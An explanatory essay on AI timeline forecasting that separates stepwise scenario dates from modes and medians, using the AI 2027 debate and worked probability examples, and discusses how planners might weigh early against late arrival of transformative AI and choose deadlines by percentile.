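Part of the argument arises because "most likely year" can mean two things. It can mean the mode of a forecast, which is the year with the highest probability after counting every way transformative AI could arrive. It can also mean the year a writer reaches by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next until AI arrives. The second date is usually earlier because it leaves out delays that are each unlikely, even though some of them will probably happen.

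Suppose a project has ten steps. Each has an 80% chance of taking one month and a 20% chance of taking four, and their durations are independent. A scenario that gives every step its most likely duration, one month, takes 10 months. But each step takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 months on average, so the expected total is 16 months, and the chance that every step takes one month is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

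| Steps that run late | Total months | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 13 | 26.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 16 | 30.2% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 19 | 20.1% | 87.9% |
| 4 or more | 22 or more | 12.1% | 100% |

The most likely total is 16 months, which is also the median. The stepwise date is six months earlier, even though the smooth story is more likely than any other single story. The smooth story has a 10.7% chance, while a story in which only the third step runs late has a 2.7% chance. But ten stories have one late step, and 45 have two.

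One commenter on the scenario made the same point with a picture in which each pixel independently has a 51% chance of being black. The single most likely picture is entirely black, but almost every picture this process produces is about 49% white. The commenter suggested choosing a summary that matters, such as the number of breakthroughs by a given date, and finding its most likely value.

Surprises can also speed things up, but this offsets little of the delay. If each step also had a 20% chance of taking half a month, reducing the chance of taking one month to 60%, the expected total would fall from 16 months to 15.

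The objection is weaker if the same cause, such as a chip shortage, delays many steps at once. For example, if there were an 80% chance that all ten steps took one month each and a 20% chance that all ten took four months each, the stepwise date of 10 months would be both the mode and the median.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms argued that AI 2027 was unrealistically smooth because it was built step by step, by imagining the most plausible next event. He compared this method to the planning fallacy. Real years include tariffs, wars and scandals, and adding a few such events would make the story more realistically strange but its details less likely. He therefore placed the most likely narrative at the end of 2027 and the median one around 2030 or 2031.

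The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, but they took the year from Kokotajlo's median when drafting began, which already allowed for delays. When Lifland calls 2027 the mode, he means the most likely calendar year for a superhuman coder. Harms's criticism therefore applies more to the events in the scenario than to its date.

Lifland recognised a problem with choosing the likeliest event at each step. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening within two years. He called such a story "degenerate", and thought in retrospect that the group should perhaps have included more surprises, although this would have given critics more to attack.

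The stepwise method also depends on how the writer divides up the possibilities. No particular advance in AI methods is likely in any given month, so a writer who goes month by month may include none. The scenario would then run late, just as one that leaves out delays runs early. The group instead judged that some advances would probably come before the superhuman coder, and then picked the most likely ones.

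Another commenter defended the early date with the example of a project that should take six months. A step-by-step plan for it covers only four, because the other two are a buffer for delays that the planner can't identify in advance. The six-month figure is better for scheduling other work around the project, but the four-month plan is easier for a colleague to follow and criticise.

The reader who had called the choice disingenuous answered that "as expected" then means a date between 2028 and 2031, and that 2027 is what happens if every improvement arrives without roadblocks. The reader is right about what the words mean, since someone who expects buffers to fill up expects six months. But that doesn't mean the scenario should have used the median. In the ten-step example, a 16-month story needs two late steps, and the writer has to choose which two, although any particular pair is unlikely.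 To set the story in 2030, the writer would have needed a specific war, shortage or failed method to explain the delay, and readers might have disputed that instead.

The group considered writing a second scenario set in 2032, near Lifland's median. Two stories with different dates would have shown the uncertainty better than either alone.

### Planning for early and late arrival

A planner can prepare for more than one date, and Ord argues that people should prepare for the whole range. Ord's example is Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which gives 28% to the present US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later terms. By that forecast, a government that prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

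Ord warns officials against picking whichever credible date suits them. If a volcano near a town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor shouldn't ignore the risk just because experts also consider a quiet year credible. Waiting until the timing of transformative AI is clear is no better, because the uncertainty will probably last until AI is already transforming the world.

Late arrival would require different preparations. By 2035, different companies could be leading with a different technical approach, AI could have caused high unemployment, and there could be a war over Taiwan. Plans that depend on today's politicians and laboratories would lose much of their value. Slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students, would have had time to produce results.

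Ord's example of a slow project is a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to any real influence. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, which reduces the book's expected value to about 80% of what it would otherwise be. If p is the chance that AI arrives first, a slow project is worth choosing over an immediate one when it would do more than 1/(1 − p) times as much good if AI did not arrive first. That threshold is 1.25 times as much good at Ord's 20%, and twice as much at 50%.

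Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. He gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance of coming within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. More important for his argument, he expects each hour of work aimed at early arrival to do more good, because few people are doing such work now, it is easier to design for a world that has changed little, and early arrival is more dangerous, so there is more harm to prevent. He also expects this work to remain useful if AI comes late, while work designed for a late arrival helps less if AI comes early.

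A planner should divide effort according to leverage, the good done by an hour of work, as well as probability. In Kokotajlo's forecast, transformative AI is less likely to arrive in the present term than in the next, but preparing for the present term deserves more effort if an hour spent on it does more than 1.25 times as much good as an hour spent on the next. If an hour does twice as much good for the present term as for any later one, and effort is proportional to probability times leverage, the present term should get 44% of the effort, the next 27%, the third 10% and everything later 19%. More than half would still go to later terms, so this much leverage doesn't justify working on early arrival alone.

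Ord also wants governments and universities to do more about early arrival. He disagrees with Greenblatt about people who already work on AI risk, because he suspects they have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early dates. Greenblatt's argument is strongest for technical safety work, which is useless if it comes after the danger. Greenblatt was most sympathetic to making an exception for work that aims to make a future with advanced AI go well, beyond avoiding disaster, because such work might have more leverage if there is more time.

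The newest forecasts support Greenblatt's view. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 as high as 65%. At that probability, a project that produces results at the start of 2028 must be almost three times as good as an immediate one to be worth choosing. At 35%, it must be about 1.5 times as good. Both figures assume no deliberate slowdown, so a planner who expects one should discount slow projects less.

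### Early percentiles, medians and modes

Some decisions do need a single date, such as when to have safeguards ready. The right one depends on the cost of being early compared with the cost of being late. Suppose that each year of readiness before AI arrives costs E, and each year of delay after it arrives costs L. Setting the deadline slightly later saves money if AI has not arrived by then and does harm if it has. The two effects balance at the date when

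F = E / (E + L),

where F is the cumulative probability of arrival.

If being late is as bad as being early, F is 50% and the deadline should be the median. If being late is nine times as bad, F is 10% and the deadline should be the 10th percentile. In Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder, the median was January 2030 and the 10th percentile was June 2027. For safeguards against a catastrophe, being late is probably much worse than being early, so the earlier date is the better choice.

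Planning for the 10th percentile also avoids most of the disagreement between forecasters. The deadline would have been nearly the same with Kokotajlo's, Halstead's or Lifland's August forecast. The length of the tail matters more for decisions whose benefits come slowly, such as whether to start a ten-year research programme.

The mode is useful when an action helps only in the year it is planned for. A laboratory that can afford extra security staff for just one year should hire them for the most likely year, if an attack would be equally harmful in any year. If the peak is flat, though, the neighbouring years are almost as good. A scenario or training exercise can also use the mode, because it needs one coherent sequence of events, but its date is a poor deadline.

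The median is better for tracking how a forecaster's views change, as long as the milestone and assumptions stay the same. But Ord considers any single year misleading for the public. He suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. A commenter proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, much as American universities publish ranges of admission test scores. The reader who had criticised the title doubted that most people would understand three numbers, and was more open to giving just the 25th and 75th.

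Harms had wanted AI 2027 to warn more visibly that events would probably move more slowly than in the story. Lifland agreed that this might have been better, but worried that stronger caveats would have undermined the group's credibility with readers who aren't used to them. A short subtitle could have said that there was roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least as fast as in the story. The newspapers might then have had an old probability to compare with the new one.
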